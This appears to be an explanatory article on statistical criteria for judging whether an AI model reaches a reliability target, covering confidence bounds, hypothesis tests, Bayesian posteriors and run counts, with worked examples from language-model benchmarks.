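# Statistical criteria for deciding whether an AI model has reached a reliability target

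## What does it mean for a model to reach a reliability target?

A reliability target is a minimum success rate, such as 80% or 90%, that someone sets for an AI model on some kind of work. To test a model against it, evaluators have the model attempt a number of tasks, mark each attempt as a pass or a failure, and use a rule to decide from the results whether the model has reached the target. Developers and researchers use such rules to judge whether a model is fit for a job, to find the smallest model that is, and to track how quickly models improve. The rules come from engineering, where people tested equipment this way for decades before language models existed. Most of the arithmetic carries over unchanged, but evaluators must define the success rate more carefully for a language model than for hardware.

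A run is one attempt by a model at one task, scored pass or fail. Suppose a model passes 17 of 20 runs, and the target, written τ, is 80%. The observed rate is passes divided by runs, here 85%. The success rate is the probability that the model passes a run drawn from a stated population of tasks and conditions, and it can't be observed directly. Collins (2010), in *Binomial Distribution*, a US Army Research Laboratory manual on reliability statistics, treats the observed proportion as an estimate of the underlying rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, does the same for language models, using separate symbols for the average of the observed scores and the unobserved mean it estimates.

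A model reaches the target when its success rate is at or above τ. An observed rate above τ is evidence of this, and with 20 runs it is weak evidence. If every run passes independently with the same probability p, the chance of 17 or more passes is

$$\Pr(X \ge 17) = \sum_{k=17}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{20-k}.$$

For p = 0.8 this comes to 41%. For p = 0.7, a model well short of the target, it is still 11%.

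### A success rate belongs to a population

A model has a single success rate only for a specified population of runs. Software engineers have long defined reliability in a similar way. As Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, the American National Standards Institute defines software reliability as the probability of operating without failure for a given time in a given environment. An operational profile represents the environment as a probability distribution over the inputs that users actually send, so the same program can be reliable for one group of users and unreliable for another. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also argue that benchmark scores cannot support claims about reliability, because a fixed set of test questions need not match the mix of demands in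 deployment. That seems too strong for a benchmark whose tasks the evaluator sampled from real use, but anyone who quotes a success rate should still say how they chose the tasks.

A reliability target can refer to the tasks in a benchmark or to the wider population of similar tasks. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. The two estimates may be similar but have different uncertainty. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, NIST obtained wider intervals for generalized accuracy because the benchmark's makers might have picked other questions. Some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not on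 the wider population. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that repeating the same tasks can make the uncertainty about the benchmark's own average arbitrarily small, but does not remove the uncertainty about untested tasks.

The population also includes the wording of the prompt. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, notes that a ranking of models can change when the worked examples in the prompt are reordered or when open-ended answers replace multiple choice. The sampling settings matter too, above all the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Miller gives the example of a set of true/false questions on which the model's chance of a right answer is spread evenly between one third and one. At temperature 1 its success rate is 67%. At temperature 0 the model always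 gives its likelier answer, so it passes every question that it used to get right more than half the time and fails the rest, which raises its success rate to 75%. If the target were 70%, the model would reach it at temperature 0 but not at temperature 1.

For agents, meaning models that act through software tools, the population also includes the tools. Milletarì and Kundu define a task's success probability for a fixed grader and a fixed agent configuration, which includes the model, the environment and the harness (the program that runs the model and carries out its commands). Even with all of these fixed, the outcome can vary by chance. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, note that an agent operating a desktop computer may complete a task once and fail it on the next attempt. They attribute this to randomness during execution,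 ambiguous instructions and variation in the agent's behaviour between runs.

To be usable, a target such as "80% reliable" needs to specify the tasks and test conditions, for example "passes at least 80% of support tickets of the kind we received last spring, with this prompt template, at temperature 1, with access to the billing database".

### Two models that are both 80% reliable

A model has a success probability for each task in the population, and its success rate is the average of these probabilities, weighted by how often each task comes up. Milletarì and Kundu illustrate this with an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on a task that makes up three quarters of the work, and 80% of the time on a task that makes up the rest. Its overall success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 35%, which differs from its success rate on each task.

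An average of 80% can hide an even wider split. One model might pass each task 80% of the time, while another always passes four tasks in five and always fails the fifth. Repeated attempts at each task show the difference. Researchers write pass@k for the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k for the probability that all k succeed. For a randomly chosen task and five independent attempts, the two models compare as follows.

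| | 80% on every task | 100% on four tasks in five, 0% on the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| A single attempt succeeds | 80% | 80% |
| At least one of five succeeds (pass@5) | 99.97% | 80% |
| All five succeed (pass^5) | 33% | 80% |

Retries make the even model more reliable, provided that someone can tell a good attempt from a bad one. They do not help the split model, so its users would do better to learn which tasks not to give it.

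Real models seem to fall in between. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the research organisation METR, reports that GPT-5, a model from August 2025, has a 50% chance of success on tasks that take a skilled human around 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

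An evaluator cannot tell from 17 passes in 20 runs which pattern produced them. If each run uses a new task drawn at random, it passes with probability 80% under either pattern, so the number of passes has the same distribution. To tell the patterns apart, the evaluator has to run the same tasks repeatedly. An evaluator who cares about the difference should also set a different target, such as a success probability of at least 80% on at least nine tasks in ten, which only the even model meets.

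A reliability target concerns only how often the model passes, but other writers use "reliability" for related ideas. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) includes a measure of outcome consistency, and an agent that fails the same task every time does well on it. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter uses the word to describe whether an evaluation would give the same answer if repeated.

### What the 95% in a confidence interval refers to

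Assume that the 20 runs used 20 different tasks drawn at random from the population. From the 17 passes, the evaluator can calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range of success rates compatible with that count. If the whole evaluation were repeated many times, at least 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true success rate. For 17 passes in 20 runs, a standard method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934 gives a lower bound of 62.1% and an upper bound of 96.8%. Many evaluators credit a model with reaching the target only when its lower bound is at or above the target, which limits how often they credit a model that is actually below it. Here the interval contains the 80% target, so the result is undetermined, meaning the data don't show whether the model reaches the target or falls short.

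Suppose a model's true success rate is exactly 80%, and an evaluator tests it many times, with 20 fresh runs each time. The interval contains 80% whenever the model passes 12 to 19 runs, which happens in 97.8% of evaluations. In 1.2% of them, the model passes all 20 runs and the interval starts at 83.2%, above the true rate. In the remaining 1.0%, it passes 11 or fewer and the interval ends below 80%. The interval contains the true rate more often than the nominal 95% because passes come in whole numbers and the method produces cautiously wide intervals. Collins calls this conservative coverage.

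The 95% therefore describes the procedure, not the probability that this particular model's success rate lies between 62.1% and 96.8%. Even specialists sometimes confuse the two. *Pass-Fail Testing* (Gilliam, Leigh and colleagues, 2009), a paper on equipment for detecting contraband, first describes the confidence level loosely as the likelihood that a system's true detection probability is at or above a chosen value. It then formally defines the confidence level as the probability that a system with exactly the chosen detection probability would have scored fewer successes than the number observed. By that definition, 17 passes in 20 runs support the claim "at least 80%" with 59% confidence, because a model with an 80% success rate would pass fewer than 17 of 20 runs 59% of the time.

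To calculate the probability that this particular model meets the target, an evaluator needs a prior, which is an assumption about how plausible each success rate was before the test. If every rate from 0 to 100% was equally plausible, 17 passes in 20 runs give a 63% probability that the success rate exceeds 80%. A different prior gives a different probability, and the choice is often contentious, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate with a family of priors and report the range of results.

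The label "95%" is also ambiguous because it can refer to two different lower bounds. The usual two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of missing the true value at each end, so its lower end is a one-sided 97.5% bound. A one-sided 95% bound ignores the upper end and allows the full 5% at the bottom, so it is higher. In Collins's tables, 17 passes in 20 runs give a lower bound of 65.6% at the one-sided 95% level and 62.1% at the 97.5% level. Both are well below 80%. With 21 passes in 22 runs, however, the bounds are 80.2% and 77.2%, so two evaluators with identical data, both claiming "95% confidence", could disagree about whether the model has reached an 80% target.

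Both conventions are defensible, since only one side of a minimum requirement matters, and evaluators need to state which convention they are using. METR (2026), for example, estimated in January 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds half the time) of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling its tasks, and it states explicitly that 2.5% of the resampled estimates fall below the lower end.

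### Where targets come from, and the two ways to be wrong

Some targets follow from a deployment need. Suppose a user wants a ten-step job to work 80% of the time, and every step must succeed. If the steps fail independently, each needs a success rate of about 97.8%. A model with an 80% success rate per step would finish the job about 11% of the time. Independence is doubtful in practice because, as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out, an agent's memory and use of tools tie the outcome of one task to the next.

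Other targets are conventions. METR reports time horizons at 50% and 80% success. It says it does not add 99% because an accurate figure would require many more tasks, those tasks would have to be very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. A conventional target therefore reflects what evaluators can feasibly measure as well as what users need.

Contracts and technical standards set a reliability requirement before testing begins. The *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 2*, which covers one-shot hardware such as squibs and explosive bolts, describes customers who write a minimum acceptable reliability into their specifications. Gilliam and colleagues describe standards for detectors that require a given probability of detection at a given level of confidence. A policy on the use of AI models could set a threshold in the same form. Testing against such requirements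 has long been routine enough that people use printed tables for it, and the tables in Collins follow the format of a set that the US Bureau of Naval Weapons published in 1964. *Assurance for sample size determination in binomial reliability demonstration testing* (Wilson and Farrow, 2018) discusses tests in which a manufacturer tests a number of units and the product passes if no more than a critical number fail.

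Any such test can pass a model whose true success rate is below the target or fail one whose true rate is above it. Reliability engineers call the probability of passing bad equipment the consumer's risk and the probability of failing good equipment the producer's risk. Both risks depend on how far the true rate is from the target. The classical approach, as described in *Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing* (2019), therefore calculates the consumer's risk at a chosen unacceptable success rate and the producer's risk at a chosen acceptable one.

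Suppose an evaluator considers a true pass rate of 70% unacceptable and 85% acceptable, and accepts any model that passes at least 16 of 20 runs (80%). A 70% model is accepted 24% of the time, and an 85% model is rejected 17% of the time. If the evaluator requires 18 passes instead, the 70% model is accepted only 4% of the time, but the 85% model is rejected 60% of the time. With the number of runs fixed, moving the cut-off reduces one risk only by raising the other. More runs can reduce both risks, but eliminating them would take an infinitely long test, according to *Reliability Demonstration Plans*, a manual chapter from Britain's Safety and Reliability Society (SaRS).

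## Why use the lower confidence bound instead of the observed score?

The simplest rule is to accept a model whose observed success rate is at or above the target. With 20 runs and a target of 80%, 16 passes are enough. This rule puts no useful limit on how often an evaluator accepts a model that falls short. A model whose true success rate is just under 80% passes 16 or more of 20 runs about 63% of the time. More runs help reject much weaker models, but this one still scores at least 80% over 200 runs about 54% of the time.

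Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, measured how often relying on observed accuracy fails in a related setting. Some software lets a model decide a case alone when its stated confidence is above a cut-off, and sends the other cases to a person. The operator promises a certain accuracy on the cases the model decides alone, and uses a labelled sample to choose the cut-off. Choosing the lowest cut-off whose observed accuracy met the target broke the promise in 147 of 190 evaluations, each of which repeated the choice on thousands of random samples, while choosing it with exact binomial tests broke the promise in none. The difference is probably smaller when testing one model against one target, because a search over many cut-offs tends to select one that scored well by chance.

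The lower-bound rule demands a margin: the observed rate has to exceed the target, and by more when there are fewer runs.

### Clearing the target is the same as passing a hypothesis test

Suppose an evaluator tests the hypothesis that a model's success rate is at or below τ, and wants to reject it wrongly at most a fraction α of the time, say 5%. Of all the success rates that the hypothesis allows, τ itself makes a high score most likely. The evaluator therefore asks how often a model with a success rate of exactly τ would do at least as well as this one did. If the model passed x of n independent runs, the test rejects the hypothesis when

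$$\Pr\nolimits_{\tau}(X \ge x) = \sum_{k=x}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, \tau^k (1-\tau)^{n-k} \le \alpha.$$

The exact lower bound L is the success rate at which the chance of x or more passes equals α. For any x of at least one, that chance rises continuously from 0 to 1 as the success rate increases, so it is α or less at τ exactly when τ is at or below L. The test uses the same probability, so the lower bound is at or above the target τ exactly when the test rejects the hypothesis.

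The rule therefore rarely credits a model that falls short of the target. Let c be the smallest number of passes that a model with a true success rate of τ reaches with probability α or less. The rule credits any model with c or more passes. A model below the target reaches c less often than a model exactly on it, so it earns credit with probability at most α. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) uses the same argument with the true success rate in place of τ to prove that the exact lower bound is at or below the true rate with probability at least 1 − α, for any number of runs and any true rate (Theorem 5.1). The paper proves this for chains of AI agents run from end to end on independent tasks, but the argument needs only runs that pass independently and with the same probability.

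The hypothesis includes a success rate of exactly τ, even though a model with that rate meets the target. No finite test can distinguish that model from one very slightly below τ, so the rule applies the same limit to both.

An evaluator can also derive the bound from the tests, as *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation* (2026) does for the probability that rewording a question leaves a model's answer no worse. The bound then summarises the tests for every value of τ at once, which is convenient when the target is in doubt. Whenever the bound is at or below the true success rate, the model meets every target at or below the bound. An evaluator can therefore check one model against 70%, 80% and 90%, or choose the target afterwards, and the chance of ever crediting the model with a target it misses is still at most α.

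### Twenty runs against an 80% target

A model with a success rate of exactly 80% passes at least 19 of 20 runs 7% of the time, but it passes all 20 only 1.2% of the time. With α at 5%, a model therefore satisfies the rule only if it passes every run. Nineteen passes give a one-sided 95% lower bound of 78.4%, just below the 80% target.

The table compares this with the rule that accepts 16 passes.

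| True success rate | Chance of at least 16 passes | Chance of 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24% | 0.1% |
| 75% | 41% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 63% | 1.2% |
| 85% | 83% | 3.9% |
| 90% | 96% | 12% |
| 95% | 99.7% | 36% |

The lower bound nearly eliminates false credit for the 75% model, but a model with a 95% success rate, well above the target, earns credit only about one time in three.

The 95% model often fails to earn credit partly because the number of passes must be a whole number. The evaluator allowed a 5% error rate, but the closest cut-off within that limit has an error rate of 1.2%. An evaluator willing to accept 7% could give credit for 19 passes, and the 95% model would then earn credit 74% of the time. With so few runs, a small change in α can greatly change how often a model earns credit.

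### A benchmark that decides by the observed rate

Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) state in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* that they use the observed rate. They gave sixteen open-weight models three kinds of logic puzzle: a chain of if-then rules, a short chain mixed with irrelevant rules, and a short chain with irrelevant rules and a premise that contradicts it. They repeatedly doubled the length of the chain, or the number of irrelevant rules, from 1 to 128. Each setting had 20 runs with different puzzles, or 40 for the contradictions. A model's "breaking point" is the first setting where it scores below 95%, and testing stopped there for all but two models. They report a 95% Wilson interval, an approximate confidence interval, beside the scores, but do not use it to determine the breaking point.

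With 20 runs, a model survives a setting with 19 passes and breaks with 18. Two of the smaller reasoning models passed exactly 19 at a chain length of 128, with Wilson intervals from 76% to 99%, and Islam and colleagues point out that each was a single error away from breaking. Even 20 passes would not have shown that a model reaches 95%. The one-sided lower bound for a perfect score is the success rate at which 20 straight passes have a 5% chance,

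$$L = 0.05^{1/20} \approx 86.1\%,$$

so the lower-bound rule could not credit any model at 95% in a cell of that size. Forty passes out of 40 would not be enough either, since they give 92.8%. One model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, had only three valid runs at a chain length of 128, because the study leaves out runs that exceed a model's context or output limit. It passed all three and so has no breaking point for chain length. Three passes out of three give a lower bound of 37%.

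Using the observed rate can also make a model appear to break when it hasn't. A model with a true success rate of 97% at every setting has an 88% chance of passing at least 19 of 20 runs at any one setting, but only a 36% chance of doing so at all eight. The procedure would therefore report a breaking point 64% of the time, even though the model's true rate was always above 95%. This may have happened with Llama 3.1 8B, which passed 18 of 20 runs with 32 irrelevant rules, after which testing stopped. Its Wilson interval runs from 70% to 97%, so its true success rate may still have been above 95%.

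The evidence for the study's main finding is stronger. On the contradictory premises, the upper end of the Wilson interval is below 95% for all sixteen models. The best of the larger reasoning models, gpt-oss:20b, scored 72.5%, with an interval from 57% to 84%. The only doubtful case is again Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which passed five of seven valid runs. Its exact two-sided interval extends to 96%.

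### Three verdicts instead of two

The Llama result fits neither "reliable" nor "unreliable", and an evaluator who uses both ends of the interval does not have to choose between them. The evaluator can credit the model, report that it is below the target if the upper bound is below τ, or call the result undetermined. With one-sided 95% bounds at each end, 20 runs and an 80% target, the evaluator credits the model for 20 passes, reports it as below the target for 12 or fewer, and calls the result undetermined for 13 to 19.

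A pass/fail verdict has to count undetermined results as either passes or failures, so readers can't tell whether a model is poor or the test was too short. If an evaluator fails every model not shown to meet the target, a model with a 95% success rate will fail 64% of the time. If the evaluator instead passes every model not shown to be below the target, a model with a 60% success rate will pass 42% of the time.

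*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing AI agents, applies the three-way rule with Wilson intervals and labels each result pass, fail or inconclusive. In its worked example, the target is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its runs. The lower end of the interval is about 79% after 50 runs and 83% after 100, so both results are inconclusive. After 200 runs, the lower end is just over 85%, so the agent passes.

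An undetermined result is a reason to collect more data, but the evaluator has to plan for the extra runs. If someone repeats the 20-run test up to ten times and stops at the first perfect score, a model with a success rate of exactly 80% would pass 11% of the time, more than double the intended limit. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn against watching a dashboard and stopping when the number looks good, and they provide a separate bound that remains valid no matter when the evaluator stops.

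Other evaluations use three similar labels but define them differently. In *Rigel-Ladon* (2026), which tests a small decision-making model, a measurement passes if its whole 95% interval is on the safe side of the threshold, but fails if the observed value is on the wrong side. With an 80% target, 15 successes in 20 runs would fail, although the Wilson interval of 53% to 89% includes the target. A model with a true success rate of 80% would fail a 20-run test 37% of the time. The rule therefore requires stronger evidence to declare success than to declare failure. That may suit a developer testing their own model, but not someone who wants to show that a model is incapable.

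*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that approves an agent if its observed pass rate is at least 95%, blocks it if the rate is below 80%, and asks for human review in between. The decision depends on the observed rate and not on the number of runs, so an agent that passed 19 of 20 runs and one that passed 1,900 of 2,000 are both approved without review.

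### Does the rule punish small samples?

One objection to the lower bound is that a model with a 95% success rate can fail the criterion because the evaluator could afford only 20 runs. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), which treats the certification of language models as a hypothesis test, shows that a model close to the target is harder to certify than a highly reliable one.

The loss is real, but switching to the observed rate does not recover the missing information. The evaluator just accepts more bad models along with the good ones. The two rules also give developers different incentives. If the target is 80%, a developer whose model has a 75% success rate does best under the observed-rate rule by testing as little as possible, since the model has a 63% chance of scoring at least 80% over 5 runs, 41% over 20 and 15% over 100. Under the lower-bound rule, the developer of a good model gains by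 testing more. For a model with a 90% success rate, the chance of credit rises from 12% with 20 runs to 88% with 100, where 87 passes are enough.

The objection is stronger when an evaluator compares models. If two models have the same success rate above the target, the one with more runs is more likely to be credited. An evaluator looking for the smallest credited model should therefore run every model the same number of times. Otherwise, the answer may depend on which models were tested more.

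### Why 5%?

Requiring the lower confidence bound to reach the target limits the chance of passing a model that falls short to 5%, but the chance of rejecting a model that meets the target depends on the number of runs. The 5% limit doesn't account for how much harm either mistake would do. If a model only suggests film titles, passing a weak one does little harm, and requiring 95% confidence may just keep a useful model out of service.

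Brom gives a formula that takes costs into account, for the choice between acting on a model's answer and sending it to a person. It carries over to crediting a model. Let C<sub>e</sub> be the cost of crediting a model that is below the target, C<sub>r</sub> the smaller cost of holding a model back for more testing, and q the probability that the model meets the target. Crediting it costs (1 − q)C<sub>e</sub> on average, so this is the cheaper choice when

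$$q > 1 - \frac{C_r}{C_e}.$$

The evaluator should credit the model when q is above 95% if a false credit is 20 times as bad as more testing, or above 75% if it is only four times as bad.

An evaluator using the lower bound can set α to a value other than the customary 5%, and can choose the number of runs so that a good model has a high chance of credit. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the formula needs q, which an evaluator can't calculate without a prior.

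### Reporting the probability that the model exceeds the target

A Bayesian evaluator starts from a prior and updates it with the results. The usual choice is the uniform prior, under which every success rate is equally plausible. After x passes in n runs, the updated distribution, called the posterior, is a beta distribution:

$$p \mid x \sim \text{Beta}(x+1,\; n-x+1).$$

Its mean is (x + 1)/(n + 2), as if the model had made two more runs and passed one. The share of the distribution above τ is the probability that the model exceeds the target. A standard identity between beta and binomial distributions, which *Standardized Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) also uses, turns it into an ordinary binomial sum:

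$$\Pr(p > \tau \mid x) = \sum_{k=0}^{x} \binom{n+1}{k}\, \tau^k (1-\tau)^{n+1-k}.$$

For 20 runs and an 80% target, the two approaches compare as follows.

| Passes | One-sided 95% lower bound | Probability that the success rate exceeds 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 59.9% | 41% |
| 17 | 65.6% | 63% |
| 18 | 71.7% | 82% |
| 19 | 78.4% | 94% |
| 20 | 86.1% | 99% |

A model that scores exactly 80% is more likely than not to be below the target, given this prior. If the evaluator credits a model only when the probability that it meets the target is at least 95%, the model needs a perfect score, as it does with the lower bound. If false credit is only four times as bad as further testing, 18 passes are enough.

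The agreement at 95% is expected because, as Brom notes, the exact lower bound is itself a Bayesian bound. Its prior is slightly more pessimistic than the uniform prior because it lacks the uniform prior's one imaginary pass. For a 95% target, an evaluator needs 58 straight passes with the uniform prior and 59 with the exact bound. In Brom's experiments, the benefit came from using a lower bound rather than from the choice of prior.

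Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, apply the Bayesian approach to language models, mainly to rank them. They run each model several times on every question, give each question its own uniform prior, and average the posteriors to get an estimate μ with a standard deviation σ. They advise against naming a winner when the models' credible intervals (the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals) overlap. In one simulation with 30 questions, two models had true success rates of 60.8% and 62.1%, and it took about 199 attempts per question to rank them correctly 95% of the time. With many questions the posterior is close to a normal distribution, so μ and σ also give the probability that a model's true success rate exceeds a target τ, which is roughly Φ((μ − τ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

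A prior that leaves the ranking of models unchanged can still distort the judgement of whether a model has reached a target. Hariri and colleagues prove that their estimate ranks models in the same order as plain average accuracy, because it pulls every model's score towards the middle in the same way, but a fixed target does not move with the scores. Suppose a model passes all 20 questions, with one attempt at each. With a separate uniform prior for each question, the estimated average is only 67%, and the probability that it exceeds 80% is under 1%. With a single uniform prior on the overall success rate, that probability is 99%. More attempts per question shrink the gap, but an evaluator with one attempt per question should put the prior on the overall rate.

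Informative priors have larger effects. Suppose a model passes 15 of 20 runs. With a uniform prior, the probability that it exceeds 80% is 23%. If the evaluator adds the results of an older version that passed 45 of 50 runs, the probability becomes 87%, even though the new version's score is below the target. The higher probability may be right if the update was minor, but badly wrong if the update broke something. In simulations by Hariri and colleagues, including one to four earlier attempts per question improved the ranking of updated models when new data were scarce, but including eight or sixteen made it worse as new data accumulated. A developer and a regulator may well disagree about how much an old version should count, which is a good reason to report the lower bound as well.

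Another advantage of the Bayesian probability is that it does not depend on the rule for when to stop collecting data, as *Bayesian sequential analysis of adverse events with binary data* (2025) explains. An evaluator can therefore keep adding runs to an undetermined result and recalculate. However, this does not limit how often the evaluator credits models that fall short. An evaluator who checks after every run and stops as soon as the probability reaches 95% will credit a model exactly on the boundary more than 5% of the time. With a large, fixed number of runs, the two approaches give similar results. *Standardized Dynamic Borrowing* shows that, with no outside data in the prior, a 95% posterior threshold has a false-credit rate close to 5% at the boundary.

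## How is the lower bound calculated, and how many runs does a target need?

The exact bound used so far is one of four that evaluators commonly calculate. The four are nearly equal with thousands of runs, but with a few dozen they can differ enough on the same data to change whether a model is judged to have reached the target. All four assume that runs pass or fail independently, so they overstate how much confidence is justified when runs are correlated.

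### Four methods

Let x be the number of passes in n runs and p̂ = x/n the observed rate. Let z be the number of standard errors for the chosen confidence level, which is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval or 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound.

The normal approximation is the textbook formula. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, note that when evaluations of language models come with error bars at all, the error bars usually rest on it. An average of many independent results roughly follows a normal curve, so the evaluator subtracts z standard errors from the observed rate:

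$$L = \hat p - z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

The true standard error depends on the unknown success rate. The formula uses the observed rate instead, which causes most of its problems.

The Wilson score method, from 1927, keeps the normal curve but avoids the substitution. For each candidate success rate p, it uses the standard error that a model with that rate would have, and checks whether the observed rate lies within z of those standard errors. The lower bound is the smallest p that passes this check:

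$$L = \frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} - z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

To compare a model with a single target, an evaluator can skip this formula and check whether p̂ − τ is at least z√(τ(1−τ)/n).

The exact bound from the previous section comes from the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses binomial probabilities instead of a normal curve. The Python library SciPy calculates both the Clopper–Pearson and Wilson intervals.

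The percentile bootstrap estimates the lower bound by simulation instead of a formula. The evaluator draws n results at random from the n observed ones, putting each back after drawing it, and records the pass rate of the new sample. After repeating this perhaps 10,000 times, the evaluator takes the 2.5th percentile of the pass rates as the lower bound. For independent pass/fail runs the simulation is unnecessary, because the number of passes in each new sample follows a binomial distribution with success probability p̂. The bootstrap is more useful when the data have a structure that the formulas ignore, because the evaluator can resample whole tasks instead of single runs, as METR does for its time horizons.

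### One result that divides the methods

Suppose the target is 70%. One model passes 100 of 125 runs (80%), and another passes 37 of 45 (82%). The two-sided 95% methods give these lower bounds.

| Method | 100 of 125 | 37 of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 73.0% | 71.1% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 72.8% | 71.1% |
| Wilson | 72.1% | 68.7% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 71.9% | 67.9% |

The model with the lower observed rate receives credit under every method. The model with 37 passes receives credit under the normal approximation and the bootstrap, but its result is undetermined under Wilson and Clopper–Pearson.

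The methods disagree because they use different standard errors. The observed rate of 82.2% is 12.2 points above the 70% target. The normal approximation calculates the standard error at the observed rate, which gives 5.7 points, so the gap is 2.14 standard errors and exceeds the required 1.96. Wilson calculates it at the target, which gives 6.8 points, so the same gap is only 1.79 standard errors. Pass/fail results vary less as the success rate approaches 100%, so under the normal approximation a lucky series of passes both raises the observed rate and shrinks the margin of error.

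For 37 passes out of 45, the Wilson interval runs from 68.7% to 90.7% and the normal interval from 71.1% to 93.4%. The Wilson interval is slightly narrower, but its lower bound is lower because the formula in effect adds about two passes and two failures to the data, which moves the midpoint down. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002) found in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions* that most of the alternatives they studied are on average shorter than the normal interval, except when the success rate is close to 0 or 100%.

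The choice between one-sided and two-sided bounds also matters here. A model with a success rate of exactly 70% passes 37 or more of 45 runs 4.7% of the time. That is above the two-sided limit of 2.5% but below the one-sided limit of 5%, so all four methods would credit the model if they used one-sided 95% bounds. An evaluator who picks the method or the convention after seeing the data can therefore get either verdict. Neither choice would change the verdict on the 100 passes in 125 runs, which a 70% model matches or beats only 0.8% of the time.

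### Where each method fails

When a model passes every run, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero and the normal interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. After three passes in three runs, an evaluator using this interval would credit the model with meeting any target, including 99.999%. The bootstrap has the same problem, because resampling a list of passes yields only passes.

Perfect scores are common in tests of reliable models. A model with a 95% success rate passes all 20 runs 36% of the time, and the normal interval then always misses the true rate. Across all 20-run evaluations of this model, the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only 64% of the time.

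In simulations, Bowyer and colleagues drew success rates evenly between 0 and 100%, generated evaluations of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for each, and counted how often each interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and the bootstrap also fell short. The Wilson interval came close to its nominal level even in small samples.

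At any particular success rate, the normal interval's coverage is more erratic than an average over success rates shows. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated this coverage exactly. For a success rate of 20% or, by symmetry, 80%, the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate 94.6% of the time with 30 runs but only 92.8% with 98 runs. Textbook safeguards do not help much. One allows the normal interval whenever np(1 − p) is at least 10, but 40 runs at a success rate of 50% meet this condition and the coverage is still only 91.9%.

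These figures include misses at both ends of the interval, but only the lower end matters for credit. With 125 runs and a target of 80%, the normal lower bound first exceeds the target at 108 passes. A model with a success rate of exactly 80% passes at least 108 runs 4.2% of the time, well above the intended 2.5%. The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson bounds require 109 passes, which such a model reaches 2.4% of the time.

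Bowyer and colleagues and Brown and colleagues both recommend the Wilson interval for small samples, along with Bayesian alternatives, and Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper–Pearson too wide. Their advice suits error bars on a chart, where the aim is coverage close to 95% on average. It is less suitable for deciding whether a model has reached a high target, because Wilson's lower bound can be too high in that case. For a perfect score the bound simplifies to n/(n + z²), so 11 straight passes give a one-sided 95% bound of 80.3%. But a model with a success rate of exactly 80% passes 11 runs in a row 8.6% of the time, which is more than the 5% the evaluator meant to allow. Brown and colleagues warn that one-sided intervals behave differently, because the lopsided shape of the binomial distribution can cause larger errors than its whole-number steps.

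Of the four methods, only Clopper–Pearson guarantees that false credit stays within the stated limit at every success rate and every number of runs. It is somewhat stricter than necessary, though less so as runs accumulate. For an evaluator whose decision rests on the bound, the guarantee seems to matter more than the extra strictness.

### How many flawless runs does a target need?

If a model passes all n of its runs, the exact bound needs no software. It is the success rate at which n passes in a row have probability α, so

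$$L^n = \alpha, \qquad L = \alpha^{1/n}.$$

Setting L ≥ τ and taking logarithms gives the number of flawless runs that a target requires:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln \tau}.$$

If the evaluator allows one failure, n must be large enough that a model exactly at the target τ has at most a 5% chance of zero or one failures in n runs, so τⁿ + nτⁿ⁻¹(1 − τ) ≤ 0.05. The requirements at the one-sided 95% level are as follows.

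| Target | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 99.999% | about 300,000 | about 474,000 |

Using the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval raises the number of flawless runs needed from 14 to 17 for an 80% target and from 299 to 368 for a 99% target.

For high targets, the upper bound on the failure rate after n runs without a failure is about −ln(0.05)/n, or 3/n. Each extra nine in the target therefore multiplies the number of runs needed by ten.

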